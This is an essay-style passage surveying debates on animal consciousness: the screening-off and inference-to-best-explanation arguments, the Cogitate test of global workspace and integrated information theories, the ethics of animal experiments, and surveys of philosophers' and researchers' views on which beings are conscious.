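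Evolution favours animals that protect themselves from injury, whether or not they feel anything, because an animal that nurses a wound is more likely to survive than one that ignores it. So once we know that animals evolved, Miller says, we should expect pain behaviour equally from animals that feel pain and animals that don't. Observing the behaviour therefore doesn't change the probability that an animal feels pain. Philosophers say that evolution "screens off" the behaviour from the feeling.

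Pain behaviour is evidence of felt pain only if it is more likely in an animal that feels pain than in one that doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that trout feel pain, and a 90% chance that a trout in pain would rub an injured lip. If she thinks an unfeeling trout would be just as likely to rub it, seeing the rubbing leaves her estimate at 50%. If she thinks an unfeeling trout would do so only 60% of the time, the rubbing raises her estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Five independent signs of that strength would raise it from 50% to about 88%.

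Miller gives two reasons to think that the probabilities are equal. First, bacteria avoid harmful chemicals, as the paramecium does, apparently without pain. Second, many philosophers accept epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effect on the body, so they must also accept that unfelt processes explain all pain behaviour.

Bacteria show that evolution can produce simple avoidance without feeling, but not that it could produce everything a dog does as easily without feeling as with it. In humans, at least, feeling accompanies the more flexible kinds of pain behaviour. If it also helps to produce them, they are less likely in a creature that lacks it. If epiphenomenalism is true and feelings affect nothing, evolution could produce the dog's behaviour just as easily without feeling. But it would also have produced other people's screams and reports of pain just as readily if nobody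 else felt anything. Those screams and reports would then be no evidence that other people feel pain, so an argument that relies on epiphenomenalism here is probably mistaken.

Miller's treatment of painkillers is more persuasive. He argues that evolution could make an animal seek relief that doesn't heal it because damage and the alarm that signals it usually go together, so an animal that acts to quieten the alarm usually helps itself. The animal can't know that fentanyl only quietens the alarm. This explains why arthritic rats drink fentanyl, and the explanation works equally well whether or not they feel anything.

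Miller also rejects the argument that dogs must feel pain because kicking one for fun is plainly wrong and would be fine if dogs felt nothing. He replies that most people think it wrong to kick the dog because they believe it hurts the dog, so the argument assumes its conclusion. His own reason for not hurting animals is caution. They may well feel pain, and someone who knows that a person may well be inside a building shouldn't blow it up.

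In Birch's dialogue, the moderate character, who is closest to Birch's own view, answers this kind of scepticism with inference to the best explanation. This means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, as a doctor does when she infers an infection from a fever and a rash. The moderate argues that it is simpler to suppose that other people have feelings than that they are all faking, or using the same words for processes that feel like nothing. Either alternative would imply an enormous, unexplained difference between the speaker and everyone else. The moderate applies the same reasoning to a toddler laughing at a toy and a dog chasing a ball. Saying that the dog has some unfelt substitute for excitement would imply a "weird gulf" between dogs and people for which there is no evidence.

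The argument from similarity to humans is convincing for dogs, which explains why few people doubt that dogs have feelings. It gets weaker as animals become less like us. It would be less strange if humans felt pain and crabs didn't, because their brains have very different structures and their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago.

### Causes that science may cite

Birch's sceptic allows inference to the best explanation in daily life, such as inferring from footprints in the snow that someone walked past. But the sceptic thinks science needs a stricter rule, taken from the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel. Scientists may explain something by a cause only if they have independently established that the cause exists and that it can produce the effect. Darwin took this rule seriously, so before using selection to explain the origin of species, he showed at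 length that breeders can transform pigeons and cattle by selecting which ones to breed, even when they don't intend the change.

According to the sceptic, we can't say that a dog chases a ball because it is excited until someone refutes both illusionism and epiphenomenalism. Illusionists doubt that conscious feelings exist, at least in the sense that most people suppose, and epiphenomenalists doubt that they cause anything.

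The moderate replies that each person has first-person evidence. He knows he has feelings because he has them, and he knows they have effects because he went back to a museum this year after enjoying it last year. The sceptic answers that psychology made progress by refusing to rely on introspection, and that scientists should try to explain what people say about their experiences rather than accept it as true.

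The sceptic's two arguments are hard to reconcile. He began with blindsight, but the only evidence that TN lacked conscious vision is his report that he saw nothing and the tests of his awareness that matched it. If scientists shouldn't take such reports as true descriptions, TN's case shows only that behaviour can occur without a report, not that it can occur without experience. The sceptic could accept this and say that experience was never a proper subject for science. But then he can't also say that science has discovered unconscious behaviour in humans and should expect it in animals.

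By the end, the moderate and the sceptic agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about which mistake is worse. The moderate thinks that missing real suffering would be so bad that scientists should accept tentative evidence of it. The sceptic prefers the traditional caution about asserting anything false, but he doesn't think his doubts entitle people to treat animals however they like, and he thinks governments should err on the side of protecting them.

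### Machines that learned to talk about pain

Inference to the best explanation can also count against feeling. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting text that people wrote. That text includes a great deal about pain, so a model can describe a toothache vividly whether or not it feels anything. A toothache is usually the best explanation when a child says that her tooth hurts, but a chatbot's training explains the same words without one. Birch has called this the gaming problem, where a system can display the signs people use to recognise feeling just because it has learned them.

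Miller's screening-off argument works in this case. It shows that the model's words, including its denials, are poor evidence either way about whether it feels anything, because companies also train models in how to talk about themselves. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested testing a system that has never had access to human writing about consciousness. If that system talked about feelings, its words would be much harder to explain as imitation. Animals are already in a similar position, since a trout that rubs its injured lip did not learn to do so from human writing.

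### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that behaviour can be enough to settle moral status, whatever produces it. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he defends a view that he calls ethical behaviourism:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
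2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of moral status, though sentience may be what gives a being that status. He argues that nobody can inspect another creature's feelings directly, so people's confidence that others have feelings must rest on something observable, and it would be inconsistent to accept this evidence from a human and refuse it from a robot. He uses "behaviour" broadly enough to include brain activity. The unresponsive patients are no objection to his view, because he doesn't claim that behaviour is necessary for moral status.

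The objection comes from the opposite case, in which something behaves as if it is in pain but feels nothing. Jilles Smids argues in a 2020 reply that the best version of Danaher's view relies on inference to the best explanation. On this version, people think a crying child matters because pain best explains the crying. But then other facts are relevant too, including what a robot is made of, how its designers built it and what they wanted it to do. If they built it to cry convincingly, its crying is much weaker evidence of pain. Smids adds that anyone who makes this inference must have a view about which property gives a being moral status, since otherwise the behaviour would not be evidence of anything.

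Danaher can answer that evolution also built humans to cry for a purpose, since a baby that cries gets fed. But the two histories still differ, because evolution didn't select babies for how well they imitated creatures that already felt pain.

Ethical behaviourism would be most useful if it settled the status of animals whose feelings people dispute. A lobster has no hidden designer, so Smids's worry about imitation doesn't arise, but deciding which being of accepted moral status it resembles is still hard. Like a rat, it responds to painkillers, but there is little good evidence that it tends its wounds as rats do. Someone has to decide which of these behaviours count and how close the resemblance must be. The marker method faces the same problem, and Danaher's principle provides no way to solve it.

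## Experiments that test theories of consciousness

A well-confirmed theory of consciousness would let people work out which behaviours and brain structures indicate feeling, instead of guessing how closely a lobster must resemble a rat before they can conclude that it feels. Scientists have many theories but agree on none. The largest attempt to test two of them against each other produced evidence against both.

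### Two leading theories

Global workspace theory began as a comparison with computer systems in which specialised programs share results through a common "blackboard". The brain also has specialised systems, such as those that recognise faces, and they do much of their work unconsciously. On this theory, the brain's workspace makes information conscious by broadcasting it to these systems. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version called global neuronal workspace theory. They think broadcasting starts suddenly, in an "ignition", once a signal is strong enough, and that it depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Fish and bees might have a workspace if broadcasting information widely is enough, but not if a workspace needs a prefrontal cortex like ours. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) write in *Consciousness science* that specifying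 what counts as a workspace is a major challenge for the theory.

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed since the 1990s, starts from experience instead. Tononi thinks every experience is specific, because it rules out countless others, and unified, because a person sees one scene and not a collection of separate patches. He concludes that a physical system can have such experiences only if its parts affect one another in a way that doesn't reduce to what they do separately. A number called phi (Φ) measures the degree to which they do. A camera's sensor has a phi of zero because its millions of light detectors don't affect one another, so cutting it in half would change nothing about how either half works.

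On this theory, any physical system with the right structure is conscious to some degree, however it behaves. That would probably include insects, and might include some things that aren't alive. But nobody can feasibly calculate phi except in very simple systems, so the theory can't yet be used to compare a bee with a crab. Tononi's group expects phi in the human brain to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex.

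### The Cogitate study

In 2018 the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others began planning an adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with opposing theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, announced its results in June 2023 and published them in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues).

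The study's 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular pictures, such as one face and one object. When the targets were a face and an object, letters were irrelevant to the task, so the brain activity they caused was less likely to come from making a decision.

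The consortium scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and locates brain activity well. It scanned another 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields and times activity better. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the two kinds of scan, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the usable data and then applied it to the rest.

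The rival camps disagreed first about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Dehaene predicted that the prefrontal cortex would contain it, while Tononi's side predicted that the back of the cortex would be enough. The researchers trained software to tell from the electrode recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. It was right more than 95% of the time using the back of the brain and about 70% using the front, when guessing would give 50%. Both theories allow this result. The software could also tell from the back which way a face was pointing. From the front, it could do so only with the magnetic recordings, and then barely better than chance, using a signal that may have leaked from further back. The participants presumably saw which way the faces pointed, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, the information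 should have been there.

The second disagreement was about timing. A person who looks at a picture for 1.5 seconds sees it the whole time, so Tononi's side predicted activity at the back of the cortex for that long. Dehaene predicted one ignition at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the information stored silently in between. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, and information about whether it showed a face or an object lasted too. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, which integrated information theory doesn't explain. At the front, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The method could detect such a pair, since it found ten electrodes with that pattern in visual areas.

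Finally, the camps disagreed about how brain areas would communicate. Tononi's side expected areas that recognise faces and objects to stay synchronised with early visual areas for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony, mostly at lower frequencies than the theory required. Dehaene expected a short burst of communication between the recognition areas and the front of the brain. The measure everyone had agreed on didn't support this, but an exploratory measure did.

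Ferrante and colleagues think that the missing synchrony is the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and that the missing second ignition is the greatest challenge to the workspace theory. They don't declare either theory the winner.

Supporters of both theories defended them after the results. Tononi's side thought the results supported their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for experience. They could also point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene emphasised the frontal response to each new picture and questioned whether participants had attended to the moment when it vanished. They may not have, but he had agreed to the prediction before anyone collected the data.

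Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when things happen in human brains because the theories' central ideas, phi and global broadcasting, are difficult to test directly. The larger reason the study couldn't eliminate either theory is that a theorist can keep the central idea and revise the anatomy. This matters for animals because the central ideas, unlike the claims about human brains, might apply to a crab, which has no cortex.

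### Slow progress since

Cogitate is one of five adversarial projects that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded. Another, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of INTREPID's experiments. The researchers were still collecting data in December 2025. Moving patterns can make a stationary dot disappear from a person's awareness. In one condition, participants then look towards where the dot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that their eyes receive the same images. If active looking is necessary for changes in what people consciously see, the dot should reappear sooner in the first condition.

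*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test closer to Tononi's central idea. The eye has no light receptors at its blind spot, so the brain's connections for that part of the visual field are different. Integrated information theory implies that this difference should distort a person's sense of space even when the nerve cells involved are inactive.

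Such projects take years and cost millions. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that with more than two dozen theories, testing a few at a time isn't practical. Even if every round of testing eliminated one theory, narrowing 24 theories to one would take 23 rounds, and Cogitate eliminated none. The psychologist Hakwan Lau, a critic of the study, told The New York Times (2025) that he didn't get the impression the results had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, who co-wrote *Consciousness science*, called the study "a tremendous piece of work" and hoped that people who weren't committed to either side would change their minds.

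Some researchers blame the theories themselves for the impasse. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that such theories have not proved useful. Owen has relevant experience, since his tennis test for unresponsive patients needed no grand theory. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the impasse to an assumption that most theories share, that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

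### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, while *Nature* was still reviewing the Cogitate paper, 124 scholars posted an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau, who has a rival theory, had reviewed the paper and helped write the letter. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* suggests that media coverage of the June results prompted the letter. The signatories objected that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Critics of the theory also objected that it implies even plants might be slightly conscious.

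They also worried that taking the theory seriously could harm how people handle clinical and ethical questions, including animal testing and abortion, as Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) explains. That may be a good reason to be careful about publicity, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who has worked on the theory, replied in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* that the letter could bring on a "consciousness winter", because people who think nobody should study consciousness would seize on the letter. The theory had more support than the letter implied. Seth, a critic of the theory, wrote in *Nautilus* that nearly half of those surveyed at the field's main conference considered it definitely or probably promising.

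The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where the critics who wrote the letter explained their objections at greater length. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view of consciousness, computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is enough to be conscious. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the charge and tried to draw more constructive lessons from the dispute.

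Calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience" seems too strong. Tononi's side said in advance which results would count against the theory, and one of those results occurred. The theory also inspired a useful test for patients with brain injuries, in which doctors stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. But the critics have a point about phi, since the magnetic test doesn't measure it, and Cleeremans and colleagues note that the test's results fit the workspace theory too.

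### What the number of theories shows

Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne listed 22 theories of consciousness in a 2022 review. A 2024 review covered more than 200 approaches, mostly because it included a wide range of views about what the world is ultimately made of as well as theories about the brain.

Both numbers overstate the disagreement because some theories answer different questions. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a 2026 review, notes that some try to explain experience itself, while others try to explain cognitive access, memory or the ability to report. A theory of experience and a theory of cognitive access could both be true. Theories can also share parts. For example, the workspace theory, integrated information theory and several others all include a role for signals that loop back from later to earlier stages of processing.

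But even a short list of theories can hide a lot of disagreement. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the brain represents itself as being in that state. They are often counted as one theory, but one of the current adversarial projects compares four versions. Even two theories can imply opposite answers about animals. Recurrent processing theory holds that looping signals within the visual cortex are sufficient for visual experience, so many animals may be conscious if similar loops in a simpler brain are enough. Higher-order theories may set a much more demanding condition, requiring an animal to have some ability to represent its own mental states.

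Counting favourable experiments cannot settle which theory is right either. Cleeremans and colleagues describe a database of 511 experiments that researchers interpreted in terms of four leading theories. Of these, 239 supported workspace theory and 56 challenged it, while 125 supported integrated information theory and 10 challenged it. An earlier analysis of the database found that only 7% of experiments had tested more than one theory. According to Mudrik and colleagues (2025), it also found that one could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods, regardless of its results. A theory may have more favourable evidence simply because more of its supporters run experiments.

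### Agreement that stops at humans

Researchers agree that consciousness in humans and other mammals depends heavily on the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They also agree that it doesn't depend in the same way on the cerebellum, which has many more nerve cells than either. Researchers have largely abandoned the once popular idea that electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles per second are uniquely tied to consciousness.

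They also share a basic method. An experimenter flashes the same faint picture many times, and a participant sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Because the picture doesn't change, differences in brain activity between the two kinds of trial may be related to seeing it. The experimenter then has to rule out other explanations, since people are also more likely to remember and talk about what they see. Cogitate instead used only pictures that everyone could see, partly to avoid this problem.

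The method depends on participants saying which pictures they saw. Experimenters can train a crow to signal whether it saw a faint light, and in 2020 Andreas Nieder's team found cells in two crows' brains whose activity followed the birds' answers and not just the light. This is evidence of access consciousness, but it is evidence of phenomenal consciousness only if the crows' signals are as good as human reports, which is disputed.

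The facts about anatomy also can't be applied directly to an octopus, which has neither a cortex nor a thalamus. Researchers would need to know which properties of these structures produce consciousness, and the theories disagree about that. Cleeremans and colleagues say there is currently no way to test directly for consciousness in other species.

Confidence that familiar animals are conscious doesn't seem to come from theories. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, 92% of the researchers thought cats were conscious, though only 39% found the workspace theory among the most promising.

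### The problem with a good animal model

The Cogitate researchers had few electrodes in the early visual areas because doctors place electrodes where they may help the patient. In animals, scientists can put electrodes wherever a theory makes a prediction, and can switch off parts of the brain. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories this way in monkeys and mice.

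Mazor, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Scientific Study of Consciousness Cannot and Should Not Be Morally Neutral*, argue that animal research on consciousness has a built-in conflict. An animal is useful for studying consciousness only if it is conscious. The more its experience resembles a human's, the more we can learn about humans from studying it, and the harder it is to justify harming it. Research on the immune system has less of this problem, because a humanlike immune system gives a mouse no moral status.

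Several experiments on monkeys followed the accepted rules. In one, researchers implanted electrodes in two macaques and held their heads still with rods while recording from them awake, asleep and under anaesthetic. In another, they restricted four monkeys' access to water so that the monkeys would work for drops of juice. In a third, they destroyed parts of the prefrontal cortex in six macaques and later killed them. These experiments raise a difficulty similar to one in research on depression. If stressed rats suffer as depressed patients do, it is hard to justify making them suffer, and if they don't, it is less clear what they can teach doctors about depression.

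The usual justification is that the benefits outweigh the harm. Mazor and colleagues accept that animal research has brought large benefits, including better treatment for anxiety. But hardly anyone would allow such experiments on captive humans who hadn't consented, however great the benefits. So a researcher who relies on this justification has to say what difference between monkeys and humans makes the experiments acceptable, and it can't be that monkeys lack consciousness if the experiment assumes they have it.

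One way out of the conflict is to hold that seeing colours has no moral importance by itself and that only suffering or self-awareness matters. A creature that saw colours but had neither capacity would then be an ideal subject. This view is consistent, but it doesn't resolve the conflict for monkeys, since hardly anyone doubts that they can suffer. Mazor and colleagues want researchers to state such views openly. They suggest that papers on consciousness in animals include a short statement of whether the choice of species depends on the animals being conscious, what the results suggest about whether they are, and how both bear on the ethics of the methods.

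Moral views can also influence which theories scientists accept. Suppose a scientist thinks that combining information from different senses is sufficient for consciousness, that consciousness gives a being moral status, and that insects have no moral status. She then learns that bees combine information from sight and touch. She has to give up one of her beliefs, and may well give up the theory because she finds its implications for bees absurd. This can be reasonable, because people can be surer about a particular case than about a general theory. The critics who objected that integrated information theory might imply that plants are conscious reasoned similarly.

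Her certainty about bees may come from habit or convenience. In one experiment that Mazor and colleagues cite, people credited lambs and sheep with less of a mind after being reminded that the animals would become food. Scientists may not be immune to this bias either. They often question whether an animal's behaviour reflects a real experience but rarely question whether a person's report does, even when the evidence is similar.

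This weakens the hope that a morally neutral science of consciousness will one day determine which animals matter, but people can still decide how to treat animals before anyone has a theory. A government can ban boiling lobsters without waiting for INTREPID, and a theory whose supporters partly shaped it to fit existing views about lobsters would be a poor reason to wait. Even a successful theory might not be enough to determine which animals matter, since, as Mazor and colleagues observe, the leading theories barely address how suffering relates to other kinds of experience. Cogitate's participants looked at faces and letters, and a complete account of how they did so might still not reveal whether a crab that can see can also feel pain.

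Moral views can also influence studies of apparent pain, because the same habits can sway researchers when they choose markers or decide how much evidence to require for a shrimp. The monkeys in the new experiments are a simpler case, because anyone who uses them to test theories of consciousness already assumes that they are conscious. The experiments aren't designed to answer the remaining moral question of whether the monkeys' kind of consciousness makes it wrong to use them in this way.

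## Surveys of philosophers, scientists and the public

Surveys can show whether people actually agree more about how to treat animals than about consciousness, and the largest relevant survey is of philosophers.

In the autumn of 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to fill in an online questionnaire. The 1,785 who completed it answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of 60 others. They could accept or lean towards a listed answer, choose several, or give another response, such as that the question was too unclear.

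*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports wide disagreement among philosophers about theories of consciousness. Of the respondents, 33.0% favoured functionalism, the view that a state is conscious because of the role it plays in the mind; 22.0% favoured dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical; and 13.3% favoured the identity theory, the view that conscious states are brain states. When asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62.4% said yes and 29.8% said no.

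Philosophers disagreed about ethical theory to a similar degree. Moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, had 62.1% support. The three main theories of right action had almost equal support: 37.0% for virtue ethics (based on good character), 32.1% for deontology (based on duties) and 30.6% for consequentialism (based only on outcomes). Some respondents chose more than one theory.

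They agreed much more about some particular cases. For example, 88.6% accepted that some cats are conscious, 81.7% thought first-trimester abortion permissible absent special circumstances, and 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible. But only 65.3% accepted that some fish are conscious, and 34.5% that some flies are. On eating animals, 48.0% thought it permissible to eat meat and other animal products, 26.5% only the other products, and 18.4% neither.

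### The chance that two philosophers agree

One way to compare these questions is to ask how likely it is that two respondents picked at random gave the same answer. If a question has three answers, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who gave each, the chance is

A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

On moral realism, 62.1% of the philosophers surveyed were realists, 26.1% were anti-realists and 11.8% gave another answer. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer is therefore 0.621² + 0.261² + 0.118², or about 0.47. This index of agreement would be 1 if everyone gave the same answer and one third, its lowest possible value, if the three answers were equally popular.

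| Question | Most popular answer | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Are some cats conscious? | Yes, 88.6% | 0.79 |
| Are some newborn babies conscious? | Yes, 84.3% | 0.72 |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 81.7% | 0.69 |
| Are some plants conscious? | No, 79.7% | 0.66 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1% | 0.60 |
| Are some fish conscious? | Yes, 65.3% | 0.49 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes, 62.4% | 0.48 |
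| Turning a runaway trolley from five people towards one | Turn it, 63.4% | 0.47 |
| Moral realism | True, 62.1% | 0.47 |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley | Don't push, 56.0% | 0.41 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | 0.40 |
| Are some worms conscious? | No, 46.6% | 0.36 |
| Are some flies conscious? | No, 38.4% | 0.34 |

The index usually falls when a question offers more answers, so it can't fairly compare moral realism with theories of consciousness, where respondents had five options besides "other". Two philosophers would agree on a theory of consciousness, or on a theory of right action, only about one time in four. The index also depends on how one groups the answers. On eating animals, it is about 0.33 if vegetarianism and veganism count as different answers and about 0.42 if they count as the same one.

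It also treats everyone in the "other" group as agreeing with one another, though one may be undecided and another may reject the question. And it ignores confidence, so two people who lean slightly in opposite directions count as disagreeing, while someone certain that cats are conscious counts as agreeing with someone who only leans that way.

The sample is another problem. Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey. Men were overrepresented, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as among invitees. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for both and found that relatively few results changed by more than three percentage points, but they couldn't adjust for differences they had no data on. For example, a philosopher with no interest in animal minds may have been less likely to answer the question about flies.

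### Theories and cases

Ethical questions and questions about consciousness are mixed together in the table. If ethics were easier to agree on than consciousness, the ethical questions should be near the top and those about consciousness near the bottom. Philosophers agreed about as much on moral realism as on the hard problem, and more on whether cats are conscious than on abortion.

A division between theories and cases fits the results better. The five questions with the most agreement all concern particular cases, two of them ethical and three about consciousness. Philosophers who hold different theories of consciousness must therefore agree about whether cats are conscious, just as philosophers who disagree about what makes actions right often agree about the death penalty. The claim about moral status requires agreement only on cases.

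But philosophers don't always agree more about cases than about theories. The two questions with the least agreement are both about cases. The question of whether flies are conscious scored close to the lowest possible level of agreement. Philosophers agreed that cats are conscious and that plants aren't, but disagreed about the animals in between. The trolley cases, which philosophers invented partly to bring out conflicts between theories of right action, produced no more agreement than moral realism did. Some theories also have broad support. For example, 72.4% of respondents accepted scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is, which gives an agreement index of 0.56.

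The choice of questions affects this too. Bourget and Chalmers looked for questions that at least half of their respondents would know, and the questions philosophers know are mostly ones they argue about. If the survey had included a question about whether it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun, the index for that question would surely have been close to 1, and ethics would look more settled. Adding a question about whether rocks are conscious would have made consciousness look more settled too.

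The surveyed philosophers were split over eating animals. Those who think cats are conscious presumably think the same of pigs and cows, yet nearly half think eating meat is permissible. Specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely to favour vegetarianism or veganism (48.7%) than respondents overall (44.9%). So philosophers can agree that an animal has experiences and still disagree about how to treat it.

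Someone who thinks moral status is easier to settle could reply that Bourget and Chalmers's question about eating animals combines several others. A person may think that killing an animal painlessly is fine and still condemn the conditions in which most farmed animals live. Philosophers would probably agree much more on the narrower question of whether it is wrong to cause animals avoidable pain. The reply is fair, but agreement on that question would also settle less. A law against causing avoidable pain wouldn't determine whether a farmer may keep pigs indoors, because people also disagree about which pain is avoidable.

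Respondents don't seem to have based their answers about particular cases on their theories of consciousness. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a blog post about the results, notes that roughly a quarter of those who reject physicalism and take a more specific view are panpsychists. Panpsychists usually think that the basic constituents of matter are conscious, but while 77 respondents favoured panpsychism, 22 accepted that some particles are conscious. Some panpsychists may locate consciousness elsewhere, for instance in the universe as a whole, and the two questions went to partly different people, but the gap still suggests that some people lean towards a theory without accepting what it seems to imply.

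Philosophers haven't moved much closer to agreement on the theories since 2009, when Bourget and Chalmers ran a smaller survey. Neither moral realism nor physicalism was among the ten positions whose support changed most between then and 2020. Most of the changes among people who answered both times were under two percentage points. The questions about fish, flies and meat were new in 2020, so the answers to them can't be compared over time.

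The 2020 answers about artificial intelligence are out of date. That year, 3.4% of respondents accepted that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39.2% that some future ones would be. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. Their median probability was 90% that a conscious computer system is possible in principle and 20% that one will exist by 2030, though the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

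### Consciousness researchers

Philosophers might disagree about consciousness because few of them study it. In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues surveyed 166 people who had attended the main conference on consciousness research in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers. The researchers counted a question as having a consensus if more than 75% of respondents gave the same yes or no answer.

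Only one of eleven general questions about consciousness met this standard. It concerned a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Of the respondents, 89.6% said that she learns something new when she first sees colour. On a question meant to capture the hard problem, 67.5% thought that something would be left out after scientists had explained everything that consciousness does, close to the philosophers' 62.4%. Francken and colleagues warn that people may have understood this question in different ways.

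No theory had a consensus behind it either. Predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, was the most popular, and 61.3% called it promising. Global workspace theory followed with 58.0%, higher-order theories with 53.8% and integrated information theory with 44.9%. Most respondents called at least three theories promising, so these figures don't show how many believed each one. Francken and colleagues point out that predictive processing was hardly a developed theory of consciousness at the time, and suggest that this may have helped its popularity. *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness* (2025) reports that a later public debate between proponents of several leading theories revealed more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is and how to identify conscious states.

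The same researchers agreed more about which beings are conscious. Nearly 80% thought babies were, 61.5% thought fish were and 26.2% thought worms were. On average, they rated monkeys, dogs and octopuses as more likely than babies to be conscious. Their figures for fish and worms were close to the philosophers' 65.3% and 24.2%. This similarity is striking, because the researchers know much more about brains than most philosophers do. Perhaps both groups have absorbed the same evidence, or perhaps both rely on the same intuitions about which animals have minds, and specialist knowledge changes those intuitions little.

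More than 75% of them also thought that people can process emotions unconsciously, which makes the distribution question harder. Dawkins's strongest argument relies on the same possibility in animals. The survey question wasn't about animals, but the answers make it less safe to treat an emotional reaction as proof of a feeling.

### Researchers who study animals

Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 people who study animal behaviour. They recruited respondents through university departments and on Twitter, so those who chose to take part were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Almost half were graduate students.

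Respondents estimated how many members of each animal group have emotions that shape their behaviour. The share who answered "most" or "all or nearly all" was 98% for non-human primates, 89% for other mammals, 78% for birds, 72% for octopuses, squids and cuttlefish, 53% for fish, and about a quarter for insects, though 67% thought that at least some insects have emotions.

The figures for consciousness were mostly lower: 92% for non-human primates, 73% for other mammals, 64% for octopuses and their relatives, and 61% for birds. Zipple and colleagues defined consciousness as self-awareness, an animal's awareness of its own existence. This is more demanding than phenomenal consciousness, because a mouse could feel pain without any idea of itself as the one who feels it. The gap between the 73% for mammals and the philosophers' 88.6% for cats therefore doesn't show that people who work with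 animals are more sceptical. The philosophers also had to accept only that some cats are conscious, not most.

One result supports the idea that people can agree about animals without agreeing on definitions. Zipple and colleagues left "emotion" undefined and asked respondents for their own definitions at the end of the survey. Of the 81 people who gave one, 56% mentioned subjective experience or something like it, 55% said that emotions respond to a stimulus, and 40% said that they motivate behaviour. People who included feeling in their definition were no more or less likely than the others to credit animals with emotions. With 81 people, the survey could have missed a modest difference but would probably have detected a large one.

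Respondents rated their confidence about each group of animals on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 4.5 for non-human primates, 3.7 for birds, 2.9 for fish and 2.5 for insects. The higher their average confidence about a group, the more of its members they credited with emotions. Confidence accounted for 92% of the variation between groups, both for emotions and for consciousness. Very few respondents were confident that any group lacked either.

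Zipple and colleagues conclude that scientists who are unsure whether an animal has emotions tend to assume that it has none. One respondent who denied consciousness to every non-human animal explained, "As far as we know. I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Someone who reasons this way answers "no" because they find the evidence insufficient, which is different from thinking that fish feel nothing.

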